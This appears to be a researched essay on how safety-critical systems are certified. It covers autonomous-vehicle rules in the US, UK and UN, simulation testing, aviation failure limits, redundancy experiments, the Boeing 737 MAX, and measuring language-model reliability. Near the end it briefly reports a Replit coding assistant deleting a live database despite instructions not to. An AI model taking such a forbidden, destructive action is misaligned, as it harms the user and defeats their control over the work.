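In *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* (September 2026), the U.S. Department of Transportation promised the first federal standards for automated driving competency, but the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that the strategy creates no binding obligations. NHTSA has moved faster to remove old requirements. In June it proposed to stop requiring brake pedals in vehicles that no human will drive, and in July it allowed Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, to deploy its vehicles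 commercially.

The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would add a safety case to self-certification. A maker would have to prepare the safety case and certify that it had done so. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the maker would not need anyone's approval and would give the document to the government only on request. The government could prescribe what a safety case must contain, but a maker could cover every required topic and still make a weak argument that its vehicle is safe. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that a draft of the bill allowed commercial deployment without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities".

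An unapproved safety case would still have some value. Investigators could use it, though only after a crash, to compare what the car did with what its maker had claimed it would do. A maker that expects this comparison has a reason to be careful.

The House transportation bill that passed committee in the spring left out the SELF DRIVE Act but included a similar safety case requirement for driverless trucks, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* (2026). In mid-November, petitioners were still urging Democrats to abandon the bill (Wilson, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*, 2026).

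### The British Act

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows the Secretary of State for Transport to authorize a vehicle that passes a "self-driving test". To pass, the vehicle must be able to drive without anyone monitoring it, to "an acceptably safe standard" and with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". The minister judges this for particular locations and circumstances, so could authorize a car for motorways in daylight but not for country lanes at night.

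The Act does not define what is acceptable, but it requires the minister to write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and British roads safer with these vehicles than without them. The minister cannot authorize any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement. Later revisions take effect after 40 days unless either House objects. A future minister could therefore loosen the principles without a vote of approval, although the two aims would still apply.

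The Act makes it easy to reimpose the restriction. The minister may suspend or withdraw an authorization after a single traffic infraction, and may suspend it while investigating a suspected one. Once a Waymo vehicle had illegally passed one school bus, a British minister could have ordered the kind of suspension that the company refused in Texas. But the Act never requires the minister to suspend or withdraw an authorization, no matter how many infractions a vehicle commits.

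The British certifier is therefore a politician whose government also wants the industry to grow. This creates a conflict of interest, especially if a company promises jobs in return for a quick decision. The Act limits the problem somewhat by requiring the minister to publish the principles in advance and report every year on how the vehicles perform.

### A careful and competent driver

British law already uses the "careful and competent" standard to judge human drivers. This standard is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. If such people drive 10% of all miles and cause 40% of crashes, everyone else causes 60% of crashes over 90% of miles, which is two-thirds of the average rate. A driverless car that crashed 20% less often than average would be safer than the average driver but not safer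 than the careful one.

The public has not agreed on how strict the standard should be. The Law Commissions, official bodies that recommend changes to British law, offered three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver. All respondents wanted driverless cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but otherwise disagreed. When a later government proposed the "competent and careful" standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some critics thought it was too low for a machine that never gets tired, while others doubted that the cars could meet it.

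On June 17, 2026, the government published ten draft principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). Most describe good driving, such as obeying traffic laws, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather, behaving predictably and following instructions from the emergency services. A vehicle should also avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, so a company could not excuse extra injuries to cyclists by pointing to fewer injuries among passengers.

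Officials have begun turning these descriptions into tests. Britain's driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have worked together to adapt the examiners' assessment framework to software. They will use it first for commercial pilots, and the Department expects it to support full authorization later. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping and has chosen a more specific benchmark, a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

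A driving test works well for people partly because examiners can assume a lot about them, such as that someone who waits properly for one school bus will almost certainly wait for the next. A software update can remove this behaviour from a self-driving car, as happened with some of Waymo's. The Department assumes that if each vehicle behaves like a careful driver, the vehicles together will be as safe as careful drivers. This is plausible, but only crash data can confirm it.

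The Department considered setting a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided against it. It argued that British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, that police collision data are unreliable in some areas, and that crash figures arrive too late to inform the first authorizations.

Trials cannot quickly show whether self-driving cars meet a numerical safety standard. Waymo's estimates imply that human drivers in its American cities have a serious crash about once every 4.7 million miles. By the rule of three, a company would need 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that its cars do no worse. A trial with 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take almost three years. The minister could still decide now, before anyone has a stake in the result, what crash rate would trigger a review once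 the national fleet has driven far enough.

The last of the ten principles requires any company that compares its vehicle with human drivers to use data representing British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". Waymo's published comparison would not qualify, even if it covered British roads, because its benchmark includes drunk drivers. Without mileage figures for drivers who meet this description, a company would probably have to build a computer model of a careful driver and compare its vehicle with that. The company would then have some freedom to decide how good the careful driver is.

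The consultation on the draft statement closed on September 9, and the government plans to put the statement to Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026). Until Parliament approves it, companies can run trials and pilots in Britain but cannot get an authorization under the Act.

### The United Nations regulation

On June 24, 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. One version, the UN Regulation, is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale and recognize one another's approvals. The other, the Global Technical Regulation, is also open to countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States.

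Neither the UN Regulation nor the Global Technical Regulation was binding by early December. The United Nations (2026) sent the UN Regulation to the participating countries on July 30, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country should start putting the Global Technical Regulation into national law, but a country may decline if it explains why in writing.

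The rules require a driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the rules do not set a single performance figure that every vehicle must reach. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the rules rely more on the maker's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

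The authority first audits the maker's safety management system, which covers how the company looks for hazards, controls changes to its software and learns from incidents. This suits a product that changes every few weeks, since no authority could retest each version. But an audit examines procedures, and a company can have good procedures and ignore them under pressure. The maker must also test its system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and use the results in its safety case.

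A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that someone can check. Suppose a maker claims that its car will not hit a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked bus. If the software needs half a second to react, a car going 30 miles per hour travels about 7 meters before it starts to brake. If it then needs 13 meters to stop on a dry road, it must detect the pedestrian about 20 meters away. The maker can test this on a track, with dummies of different sizes and in different light.

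An assessor might ask what happens if the pedestrian appears only 10 meters ahead. No sensor can see through a bus, so the maker has to show that the car slows to just under 20 miles per hour whenever it passes one. The maker also needs a separate argument for wet roads, where braking takes longer. This questioning is the main strength of a safety case, because it can reveal a danger before anyone has been hurt. But the people who write a safety case want it to succeed and may not look hard for objections, which is its main weakness. It therefore needs a skilled assessor, which the American bill would not guarantee.

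After approval, the maker must report critical and significant incidents, and its vehicles must record data on the system's performance, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The authority can then check whether the safety case was right. If the car from the example hits someone beside a parked bus, the recorded speed will show whether it slowed down as the maker promised.

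The UN text leaves makers much room to interpret the "competent and careful" standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes draft guidance under which each maker explains how it applies the standard, and no method is presumed better than another. One maker might compare its car with a computer model of a good driver, while another might test its car against a list of good driving habits. This flexibility is reasonable while nobody knows which method works best, but it also lets a maker choose the method that its car passes most easily, and the public will not be able to compare two approved cars.

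Mutual recognition adds to the problem because a maker can apply to whichever country's authority it expects to be quickest or most lenient, and other countries will generally accept the approval. Switzerland asked whether the regulation's requirements for an authority's expertise also apply to countries that accept an approval, and Britain replied that they apply only to the country that grants it. Small countries therefore don't have to hire specialists in driving software, but they depend on assessors they did not choose.

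### Making rare crashes happen in simulation

Because road tests would take billions of miles to measure the death rate, both Britain and the UN accept simulation as part of the evidence. Ordinary simulation has the same problem as ordinary driving, since almost every simulated mile is uneventful. Engineers therefore use importance sampling, in which they make dangerous situations much more common in the simulator than on real roads and then correct the result for the difference.

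For example, suppose that the car in front brakes violently in 1 of every 10,000 encounters. The software under test crashes in 2% of those encounters and in no others, so its true crash rate is 2 per million encounters. At natural frequencies, a tester would have to simulate about 50 million encounters to see 100 crashes, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. With importance sampling, the tester needs far fewer:

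1. Set the simulator so that the car in front brakes violently in half of all encounters, and run 10,000.
2. About 5,000 of them involve violent braking, and the software crashes in about 100. The raw crash rate is 1%, which is far too high.
3. Divide the real probability of violent braking by its probability in the simulator: 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Each crash counts as 0.0002 of a crash.
4. The 100 crashes add up to 0.02 of a crash in 10,000 encounters, or 2 per million.

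The tester gets a correct estimate from 10,000 encounters that is about as precise as one from 50 million. In general, if a situation *x* has probability *p*(*x*) on real roads and *q*(*x*) in the simulator, a crash in that situation gets the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). The sum of the weights divided by the number of runs estimates the real crash rate, if the simulator can produce every situation in which the software might crash.

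Early studies applied this to single maneuvers. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) used records of ordinary driving to model how people change lanes, made the simulated drivers take more risks, and searched by computer for the most efficient way to do so. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (2016) did something similar for one car following another.

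Whole drives are harder because they involve many vehicles making many choices, and the tester has to multiply the weights of all the altered choices. If a simulator doubles the probability of each of 20 risky choices and all 20 occur, the drive gets a weight of 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. Most of the simulated crashes then contribute almost nothing to the estimate, which depends on a few with large weights.

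In 2023, Feng and colleagues reduced this problem by changing the simulated traffic only at the few moments when another driver's choice could cause a crash. They trained the simulated drivers by trial and error and removed uneventful moments from the training data to concentrate the useful information. They then tested a real automated car on a track, surrounded by simulated traffic. Their method sped up the evaluation by several orders of magnitude.

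The tester still has to guess which situations are dangerous for a particular car, and a poor guess undoes much of the reduction in testing. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) builds on the 2023 method by adapting the simulated traffic to the car being tested.

### What the simulator leaves out

The main objection to this kind of testing is that a simulator contains only the situations that somebody thought to include. Importance sampling can make this worse by running fewer tests of situations that look safe. In the braking example, suppose the software also has an unknown fault that causes a crash in one of every million ordinary encounters, bringing its true crash rate to about 3 per million. The 5,000 ordinary encounters in the test have only a 0.5% chance of revealing the fault, so the tester will almost certainly report 2 per million.

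If the fault did appear, that one crash would get a weight of about 2, because ordinary encounters are half as common in the simulator as on the road. The estimate would jump from 2 per million to about 202 per million. The method is therefore precise for the dangers the tester chose to study but very imprecise for others, and the calculated margin of error usually doesn't reflect this imprecision.

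A simulator may be unable to produce some failures. If it models only the car and the traffic, it could run for a billion miles without a mistake like the one Waymo's remote assistant made in Austin.

The correction also depends on knowing how common each danger is on real roads. If the tester assumes that drivers brake violently in 1 of every 10,000 encounters but the real figure is 1 in 5,000, the software's true crash rate is twice the tester's estimate, and the simulation will not reveal the error. A simulator built from traffic in Phoenix could give the wrong weights for Glasgow, which is one reason to require local data, as the British draft does.

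Regulators ask makers to show that their simulators are credible. The EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, include criteria for judging results from "virtual toolchains", the linked programs that simulate the car, its sensors and its surroundings. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* describes UN guidance that also covers simulator credibility.

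The most direct way to check a simulator is to repeat some of its tests with a real car. If the simulated car stops on a wet road in 18 meters and the real one needs 21, the simulator will miss some collisions. The assessor should choose which tests to repeat, because the maker will know which ones its simulator handles well.

This can show that a simulator is accurate for the situations it contains, but not that it contains enough of them. The best evidence of whether it contains enough comes from incidents on real roads. For each incident a maker reports, an authority could ask whether the maker's simulator already included that kind of situation. If it usually did not, the authority would have good reason to distrust a low simulated crash rate, even if every repeated test had matched.

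## Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

British and UN regulators decided against setting a maximum crash rate for self-driving cars, but aviation regulators have used numerical limits for decades. The strictest limit allows any failure that would probably destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can fly an aircraft long enough to confirm that it meets this limit, so certifiers rely mostly on how engineers designed and built it.

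### Where the number came from

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces the limit to British work on Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in the 1960s. British officials reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours.
2. About a tenth of them came from the design of the aircraft's systems, so the limit for all such accidents together should be one in 10 million hours.
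3. Adding up the probability of every hazard was impractical. The officials assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each one a limit of one in a billion hours.

These figures are all rough. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* starts from about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s and says the limit for aircraft systems was meant to improve on that record. The figure of 100 catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft was a convenient assumption, and an aircraft with 300 could meet the limit for each one and still exceed the total allowed. The FAA also accepts a calculated rate of up to three times the limit as close enough, and says its figures are not goals for the accident rate.

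The limit is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini calculated in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a failure at exactly this rate would have about a 10% chance of happening at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If each aircraft had 100 failure conditions at this rate, the fleet would have about ten catastrophic accidents.

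### Why testing cannot confirm it

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one per billion flight hours takes about three billion flight hours without a failure. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 340,000 years, and a thousand aircraft would need about 340 years.

One way engineers have tried to get around this is to fix each bug that testing reveals, plot how fast the failure rate falls, and extend the line. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, applied this method to data from an earlier experiment on six programs. One program's chance of failing on a given input had fallen from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. But as testers remove the common bugs, the remaining ones are rarer and take longer to find. If the trends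 continued, finding just the last bug that had to be fixed to meet the limit would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini asked what can be inferred about a program's future reliability from a failure-free record. Suppose an observer knows nothing about the program beforehand and treats every failure rate as equally plausible. The program then runs for *t*₀ hours without failing.

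1. If the failure rate is *λ* per hour, the chance of a clean run of *t*₀ hours is e^(−*λt*₀). High rates become implausible, and the observer's belief about *λ* now has the density *t*₀e^(−*λt*₀).
2. For a given *λ*, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is e^(−*λt*).
3. Averaging this over the observer's belief gives *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

If *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half. A thousand hours without a failure therefore supports only an even chance of another thousand, about a 9% chance of another 10,000, and a 0.1% chance of another million. An observer who wants even odds of a billion more failure-free hours must first see a billion, unless he has another reason to trust the program.

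Faster computers have weakened the argument that testing would take too long. If engineers could run a flight-control program a thousand times faster than real time on 10,000 computers, they could simulate three billion hours in less than two weeks. Looking back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that much longer simulated tests had become feasible. They thought this made other doubts more important, such as whether the test equipment works properly and can detect a wrong answer. A simulator with a one-in-a-million chance of omitting some deadly situation can't support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, however long it runs.

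### What certifiers rely on instead

Certification starts with a list of ways the aircraft's functions could fail. Engineers classify each failure by how much harm it would do, and the class determines the highest acceptable rate and how much evidence the certifier wants.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
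| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to fly reliably | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

Failures with no effect on safety, such as a broken entertainment screen, have no frequency limit. Each other class of failure has its own limit, so an airline can't offset a lost aircraft by having fewer broken reading lights.

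Under a separate rule, engineers must assume that any single part will fail during a flight, and they must ensure that no such failure is catastrophic, however unlikely it is. They therefore add backups. If a pump and its backup each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion. Engineers can measure a rate of one in 100,000, so redundancy lets them use evidence about fairly common failures to support a claim about very rare ones.

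A backup gives no protection if it has already failed unnoticed. In an FAA example, such a hidden fault is present at most one-thousandth of the time. The other failure needed for a catastrophe may then happen at most once in a million hours, which limits the combined rate to one in a billion hours.

The calculation also fails if one event disables both pumps. A fire can burn through two cables that run side by side, and a mechanic can make the same mistake on both engines. The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show they are independent. Engineers therefore check each zone of the aircraft for shared causes and physically separate the backups.

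These methods do not work for software bugs. Software does not wear out, and two copies of a program contain the same mistakes, so a second computer running the same code will fail on the same input. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours excluded software faults.

For software, certifiers instead use DO-178C, a standard for how software is developed. If a failure could be catastrophic, the software is Level A and the developer must meet 71 objectives. Developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement. People who did not write the software must check much of the work. Tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change its outcome. For example, if a program deploys a brake when the wheels are on the ground and the engines are idle, tests must show that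 changing either condition alone changes whether the brake deploys.

A developer who does all this gets approval without estimating how often the software will fail. The standard is based on the assumption, surely true, that more careful work leaves fewer dangerous bugs, but it doesn't specify how many.

### Whether a good process is enough

Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators demand a very low failure rate, find that nobody can prove it, and then accept weaker evidence. They thought good practice had some value but wanted to know how much confidence it justified. In 2011 they complained that the industry still had little hard evidence about this. Nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

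Their 1993 paper shows how little a good track record can prove. If a method has succeeded in all *n* previous projects, and the observer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, this is 11/12, or about 92%. The remaining 8% chance that the next program misses the limit of one in a billion is hard to reconcile with a claim that it meets the limit. Even this figure assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that the old ones are known to have succeeded.

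Some engineers drew the opposite conclusion from the same arithmetic, arguing that if nobody can demonstrate a rate of one in a billion, certifiers are right not to ask for it in software and should concentrate on good practice. The industry's record supports them. The FAA says it has kept the Concorde-era figures because experience in service shows that the whole approach, including the design rules, produces acceptable safety.

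This record is good evidence for the reliability of another conventional airliner, built by experienced people who make small changes at a time. It is much weaker evidence for a new kind of software, since the past success may have depended on features that the new kind lacks. Littlewood and Strigini proposed admitting the uncertainty and letting society decide whether to accept it, which is more honest than treating a completed checklist as if it established a failure rate.

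### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Because copies of a program share the same bugs, an obvious remedy is to have two teams write different programs for the same job. Airbus did this for part of the wing controls on its A310. Some advocates of this approach assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. If so, two programs that each failed once in 10,000 uses would fail together once in 100 million.

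*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a simple anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

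Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, only 127 such cases would be expected, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program.

The students had not copied each other, but some problems are harder than others, and people tend to get the same things wrong. More than one student, for example, forgot that three points can lie on a line in two different orders. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each of two programs fails on a random tenth of these and never on the rest. Each program then fails once in 1,000 inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million inputs. Instead, both fail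 on 1% of the hard inputs, which is once in 10,000 inputs overall. Adding the second program therefore makes failure 10 times rarer, rather than 1,000 times.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. Later experiments also found shared failures, including a recent one that used AI instead of students. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents built on 23 different models and got 48 programs that passed the first 200 tests. On a million further tests, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 predicted. Many made the same geometry mistake, drawing a circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contained them. Programs written in different languages by different companies'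 models often failed on exactly the same inputs.

Redundancy still reduced errors. When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Much of this drop came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures, so voting improved less on a typical program than on the overall average. Voting protects well against a mistake that only one program makes, but not against one that most of them share.

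The value of using a second system to check the first depends on how often the second fails on inputs where the first one fails, and its overall error rate may be a poor guide to that. If each system fails once in 10,000 cases but the checker misses a tenth of the first system's failures, the pair fails once in 100,000 cases. Measuring joint failures directly brings back the original problem of needing too much testing. Butler and Finelli describe two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. Testers who ran the pair for 100 years would most likely never see a joint failure. They might then conclude that the programs were independent and claim a failure rate hundreds of times too low.

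### Combining a clean record with other evidence

Besides a program's test record, certifiers usually know who wrote the program, how it was checked, and how similar programs have performed. Conservative Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the record of failure-free operation, while assuming the worst about everything the certifiers don't know.

Suppose that, before a program enters service, assessors are 90% confident that it contains no fault that could cause a catastrophe. They have no idea how often it would fail if it did contain one. The program then runs for some period without failing, and they want to know the chance that it will run for a second period of the same length without failing.

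1. If the program is faulty, let *y* be its chance of surviving one period.
2. Its overall chance of surviving the first period was 0.9 + 0.1*y*, and its chance of surviving both was 0.9 + 0.1*y*².
3. Since it has survived the first, its chance of surviving the second is (0.9 + 0.1*y*²)/(0.9 + 0.1*y*).
4. The certifiers don't know *y*, so they use the value that gives the lowest answer. This is about 0.49, and the answer is 97%.

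The worst failure rate is in the middle because a program that failed often would probably have been caught in the first period, while one that hardly ever fails would probably get through the second without failing. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) cites a proof that the most pessimistic belief puts all of the doubt on a single failure rate.

A 97% chance is far better than the even chance that the clean record alone supports. The improvement comes from the certifiers' initial 90% confidence. If they had started with 50% confidence, the chance would have been 83%.

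By the same method, the program's chance of never failing stays above 90% however long the aircraft fly, because the certifiers are at least that confident that it has no dangerous fault. A program that failed at the limit of once in a billion flight hours would also have about a 10% chance of failing during the life of a large fleet. By this measure, 90% confidence that a program has no dangerous faults gives about as much assurance as showing that it meets the limit, and it seems far more attainable.

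But the certifiers need a good reason for the 90%. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, eight similar projects that all produced fault-free software would justify it, if anyone could know that the software was fault-free. Testing raises low initial confidence only slowly. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example for self-driving vehicles in which assessors start with 80% confidence and reach 84% after 200 scenarios without a failure. Another 1,000 failure-free scenarios from an earlier setting bring them to 90%, and further evidence from that setting adds little.

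The simple calculation also assumes that surviving the first period doesn't change a faulty program's chance of surviving the second. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops the usual assumption of independent tests and finds that more successes can eventually reduce a cautious assessor's confidence. This can happen because, if the tests are closely related, a system slightly worse than its target might also produce a long record without failures.

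The method fits staged release well. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company limits early use and expands it as the operating record supports predictions further into the future.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The class of a failure determines how much evidence is required, so a misclassification can undermine the analysis that follows. In the United States, the manufacturer often does much of this work. The FAA has too few engineers to examine every part of an airliner, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to make findings on its behalf.

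Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in May 2017 with a new software function, MCAS, that could push the nose down if a sensor showed it pointing too high. MCAS used one sensor at a time. In October 2018, a false reading activated it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the pilots lost control. The same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

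Boeing had classed an unintended activation of the 737 MAX's MCAS software in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic, so the rule against catastrophic single failures did not apply and the software could rely on one sensor. The classification assumed that pilots would quickly recognize the problem and correct it. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing had not tested this assumption with all the alarms that a failed sensor could set off at once.

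A small error in the assumption that pilots will respond correctly can put the crash rate far above the limit. Suppose a sensor fails in a way that requires the crew to respond once in 100,000 hours, which is acceptable for a major failure. If one crew in 100 can't recover, the aircraft crashes once in 10 million hours, a hundred times the limit for a catastrophic failure. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify crew errors. Under its guidance, if the warning is recognizable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis can treat the pilots' response as successful, which leaves out the one crew in 100 that can't recover.

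In December 2018, between the two crashes, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had already told pilots how to respond, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A rule that set in advance the level of estimated risk at which a fleet must be grounded might have forced a different decision.

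Delegation was only part of the problem. A Boeing employee who delays a certificate may harm his career, and competition with Airbus gave the company a strong reason to avoid changes that would require new pilot training. But the FAA's own staff were also working from false information, because two of Boeing's technical pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS, as the company admitted in 2021. If the FAA took the work back, its engineers would still have to learn most of what they know about a new aircraft from its manufacturer. Delegation gives the work to people who understand the design, and airliners became very safe while the FAA was using it.

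The case for government control is strongest for the assumptions that determine how a failure is classified. These are far fewer than the parts to inspect, and an error in one can do more harm. Congress moved in this direction in 2020, when it barred the FAA from delegating certain safety findings until the agency has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond. The FAA's 2024 guidance also implements Congress's instruction that manufacturers clearly document failure modes and pilots' response times.

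The crashes also weakened regulators' trust in one another. European officials had largely relied on the FAA's work, but they carried out their own review before letting the MAX fly again. Boeing fixed MCAS with conventional safeguards. The system now compares readings from two sensors, does not activate if they disagree, and cannot push the nose down repeatedly in response to the same event.

### Machine learning in aircraft

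Machine learning makes the usual software rules hard to apply. Under DO-178C, an inspector can trace a requirement to the lines of code that meet it. A neural network that recognizes runways gets its behavior from millions of numbers set during training, and no group of them corresponds to a requirement such as "do not mistake a road for a runway". Testing every line of code also proves little, since the network may run the same few lines of arithmetic on every image.

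European guidance was more detailed at the start of 2026. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had developed an approach called learning assurance, which extends careful development to the data used for training and testing. A developer defines the operating conditions, shows that the training images cover them, keeps separate images for testing, and checks that the trained network behaves the same way once installed on the aircraft's computer. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed guidance based on this work, and took comments until February 2026. The proposal covered systems that assist people or work alongside them, and left more autonomous ones for later.

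The FAA's 2024 roadmap sets out principles instead of detailed requirements. It separates systems that engineers train and then freeze from systems that keep learning in service, and it favors starting with low-risk uses. Freezing a system before approval avoids the worst of the problem with updates, because every aircraft flies the version that the certifier examined. A joint American and European industry committee has been drafting a standard for developing machine learning in aviation.

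Learning assurance is open to the same objection as DO-178C, and there is less experience with which to answer it. A developer can collect data carefully and still not know how often the network will fail. Testing can measure a failure rate of one in 10,000 landings, but a function whose failure would be catastrophic must fail far less often than that.

One solution is to accept that the network may fail and use a simpler program to catch its failures. Engineers call this run-time assurance, and the standards body ASTM has published a practice for using it in aircraft. A monitor checks the network's commands against a few fixed rules, such as a minimum height above the ground. If a command is about to break a rule, the monitor hands control to a conventional autopilot. US Air Force F-16s already have a similar system for human pilots. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, perhaps because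 the pilot has passed out, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up.

The monitor can be small enough for engineers to check exhaustively or prove correct, which allows a better calculation than the one Knight and Leveson discredited. Engineers only need to estimate the chance that the monitor contains any fault, without assuming that the two programs fail on different inputs. A monitor with no faults catches every dangerous command, whatever input caused it. The chance of a catastrophe is therefore no more than the network's failure rate multiplied by the chance that the monitor is faulty.

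If the network makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours and engineers are 99.9% confident in the monitor, the result is one catastrophe in 10 million hours. That rate is a thousand times better than the network's alone but still a hundred times worse than the limit. Engineers could feasibly gather enough evidence to support both the network's error rate and their confidence in the monitor. Reaching one catastrophe in a billion hours would take 99.999% confidence in the monitor, or a better network.

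The calculation also requires that the conventional autopilot can always recover and that a short rule can describe every danger. These conditions are realistic for height and speed. They are much harder to meet for a system that communicates with air traffic control, because no simple program can detect whether the network has misinterpreted an instruction.

The monitor needs accurate information, too. If it uses the same camera as the network, fog can impair both. An unnecessary takeover can also be dangerous. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX was far simpler than a neural network and worked as its designers had specified, but it acted on a false reading from one sensor.

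## Measuring rare failures in language models

A simple monitor can stop an autopilot from flying too low, but no short list covers everything a language model must not say or do, so a certifier would need to know how often the model itself fails. Developers usually publish scores on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with known answers. A score of 97% could be read as a failure rate of 3%.

A certifier should not treat a benchmark score as a measure of reliability. The score counts all errors equally, so an answer in the wrong format lowers it as much as a deleted file. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. The score also usually comes from one attempt at each task, so it cannot distinguish a model that always fails the same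 3% of tasks from one that fails every task 3% of the time. The tasks are hand-picked, and their answer keys can be wrong. In one popular benchmark, 24 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks contained errors.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured how much is missed when a model attempts each question only once. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four close variants. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They based each group on a question that at least one of five leading models had got wrong at least once in four tries.

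The study covered 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the question variants in a group. They reached 100% when given four tries and credit for any success, so they could solve these problems but did not do so every time. Questions about images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with them than with text questions.

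The researchers picked questions that models tend to get wrong, so the 86% is not an estimate of how often models fail in ordinary use. But the result still shows that a model can score 97% and be a poor choice for a job that requires making the same simple judgment thousands of times.

### Measuring reliability apart from ability

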